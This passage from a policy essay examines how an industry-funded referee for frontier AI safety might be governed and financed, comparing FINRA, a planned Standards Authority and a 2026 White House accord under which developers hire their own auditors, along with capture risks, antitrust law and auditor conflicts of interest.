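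The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how developers should carry out their voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should also run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already runs some, but 李 reports that part of the group doubted the Center had the resources to test increasingly complex models. Possible leaders of the authority included the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, though the group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

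Membership and the definition of a frontier model were also unsettled. The group did not expect the first evaluations to cover Meta or many developers of open models. Stan noted that the authority's enforcement powers were still undefined. None of these reports described a funding rule. The companies don't appear to have announced a launch by early December.

Without a law behind it, the authority would have tasks like FINRA's but no compulsory membership or SEC review of its fees. It would start as a pact among three companies, and as in the earlier example, a group that small can do useful work but gives other companies a reason to stay out.

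### The White House accord

The companies that signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 will each hire their own referee rather than share one. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, including both companies whose chiefs had opposed the draft order. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary, each company promises to run internal controls on its models, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

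President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and for now it has no announced enforcement mechanism, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord's text, quoted at length in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, says that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

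On 3 December the signatories met with the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives 31 December for hiring an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for having minimum internal standards in place. The companies will also "aim" for the board committee to meet by the end of January. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

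The accord has no common bill for anyone to free-ride on. But the six auditors may each develop similar tests, and the results may be hard to compare.

| Task | FINRA | Planned Standards Authority | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the budget | Board, half of it public members | Not announced | No common budget |
| Assess shares | By revenue, trading and staff, with SEC review | Not announced | Each company pays for its own auditor |
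| Verify compliance | Its own examiners | Certified auditors, possibly its own tests | An auditor that the company chooses |
| Settle disputes | Arbitration and mediation | Not announced | No procedure |
| Penalise or exclude | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not announced | No penalties |

The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* points out that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to punish a company that breaks a public promise, so the accord may have some consequences. The FTC would then be a referee of last resort that taxpayers already fund. But a company can easily keep a promise to hire an auditor without learning much from the audit, and Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

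In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, published a draft treaty on superintelligence that gives disputes much more attention. Under its dispute article, a state that suspects another of breaking the rules can ask for an explanation, then turn to the treaty's agency if the answer is unsatisfactory. The accord gives a company that doubts a rival's audit no comparable route. The treaty's procedure is meant for governments and assumes they have already agreed to create and fund the agency, so it does not solve the second-order problem either.

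### Capture and the charge of a cartel

A referee that depends on a few large companies may come to serve them. In the earlier example of revenue-based shares, the largest developer paid $25 million of the $50 million budget. If it could leave freely, it could threaten to halve the referee's income over an unwelcome ruling. No single firm has that much power over FINRA's finances. FINRA also aims to hold at least a year's spending in reserves, which were originally funded by its sale of the Nasdaq stock exchange. A reserve of that size would let the AI referee replace its largest payer's contributions for two years.

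Companies can also capture a standards body through votes. In the 1980s, American makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential electrical code. They recruited people to join the association that wrote the code, paid for them to attend its annual meeting, and won the vote 394 to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that this campaign was not immune from antitrust law.

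An independent board majority would make such tactics less useful, but few people both understand frontier models and have no ties to the companies that build them. Paul Christiano, a candidate for scientific adviser to the Standards Authority, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the government's testing centre. Excluding everyone with such ties would deprive the referee of much of the available expertise. A more practical rule would let them advise on standards but keep them off panels that judge a company they have ties to.

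In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times, Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who gets to write them. The earlier example of a strong developer that over-funds a standard because it burdens rivals shows that such a motive is possible, but it isn't evidence that these companies have it.

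The charge is more serious if the referee has more power. A body that only publishes tests for anyone to use can do little harm to Cohere, but one that can keep a model off the market could do a great deal and would need outside review of its decisions. The referee could also charge smaller companies lower fees and guarantee them seats on its board, as FINRA does by reserving three for small firms. Leaving smaller companies out of the first evaluations would spare them some costs, but they might later have to follow rules they had no part in writing.

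### Competition law

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked in September for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety standards. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that people could see this combination as "moat digging". Ferguson is also a vice chair of the task force that oversees the accord.

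Two Supreme Court cases about the New York Stock Exchange suggest that fair hearings and active government supervision might reassure a court. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had made its members cut their private telephone lines to a nonmember dealer without giving him a hearing. The Court found that this violated antitrust law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court allowed the exchange to fix commission rates because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise them and the SEC had used it.

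A referee that excludes companies therefore needs fair hearings, and is legally safer if an agency supervises it under a statute. Without federal oversight, the Standards Authority would lack that protection, so its founders may keep its powers weak for legal as well as commercial reasons. Even without a waiver, a neutral referee lowers the legal risk of sharing sensitive figures, because developers can report them to the referee instead of to each other.

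### Auditors and companies outside the system

Auditors face a conflict of interest when the companies they judge can replace them. Suppose an audit contract brings an auditor $1 million a year in profit, and an honest but harsh report cuts its chance of renewal from 90% to 50%. That report costs the auditor an expected $400,000 in the next year alone. The Cato Institute considers letting companies choose their auditors one of the accord's advantages, since it avoids government licensing and adapts easily. An auditor with a valuable reputation also risks damaging it by approving a dangerous model. But outsiders may learn of a bad audit only after an accident, and by then the auditor may have collected years of fees.

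The best evidence on how to remove this conflict comes from a two-year field experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Because the experiment combined these changes, it can't show how much random assignment achieved alone. Pollution readings are also much easier to recheck than opinions about a model's behaviour.

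A referee also has no direct power over companies that never join. It can withhold a certification mark that customers or insurers may require, but this works better against a company that sells to banks than against one that releases free models from another country. According to The National, the British government wants to use its G20 presidency to build a coalition of countries that regulate AI. Such a coalition could extend common rules to more companies. Until then, a strict referee has to consider whether its demands will drive developers to leave.

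### Comparing the remedies

The remedies address different weaknesses, so a referee may need more than one of them.

| Remedy | What it helps with | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory levy | Default, and threats to withdraw money | Needs a law and doesn't reach most foreign companies |
| Independent board majority | Control by the largest payers | Independent experts are scarce, and it raises no money |
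| User fees | Charging those who use a service, and discouraging delay | Raises little from a few cases and can deter complaints |
| Random assignment of auditors | Auditors' dependence on their clients | Needs several qualified auditors and someone to run the draw |

The levy is the only one of the four that stops a company from avoiding payment by leaving. But a legislature can abuse or neglect its power over the amount, for example by cutting the budget after a donor complains. The government accounting board's funding arrangement offers some protection, because the money goes from brokers to the board without an annual vote in Congress.

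Congress is deadlocked over AI legislation, so developers are unlikely to face a levy soon. Random assignment of auditors could start earlier. The six signatories could pay their audit fees into a common pool and draw lots among auditors that had declared no conflict of interest. With only three qualified auditors, each would handle two companies a year, and none could win work by being lenient with a particular client. The auditors might still be lenient with all six in the hope of consulting contracts, so the companies would also have to agree not to hire them for anything else.
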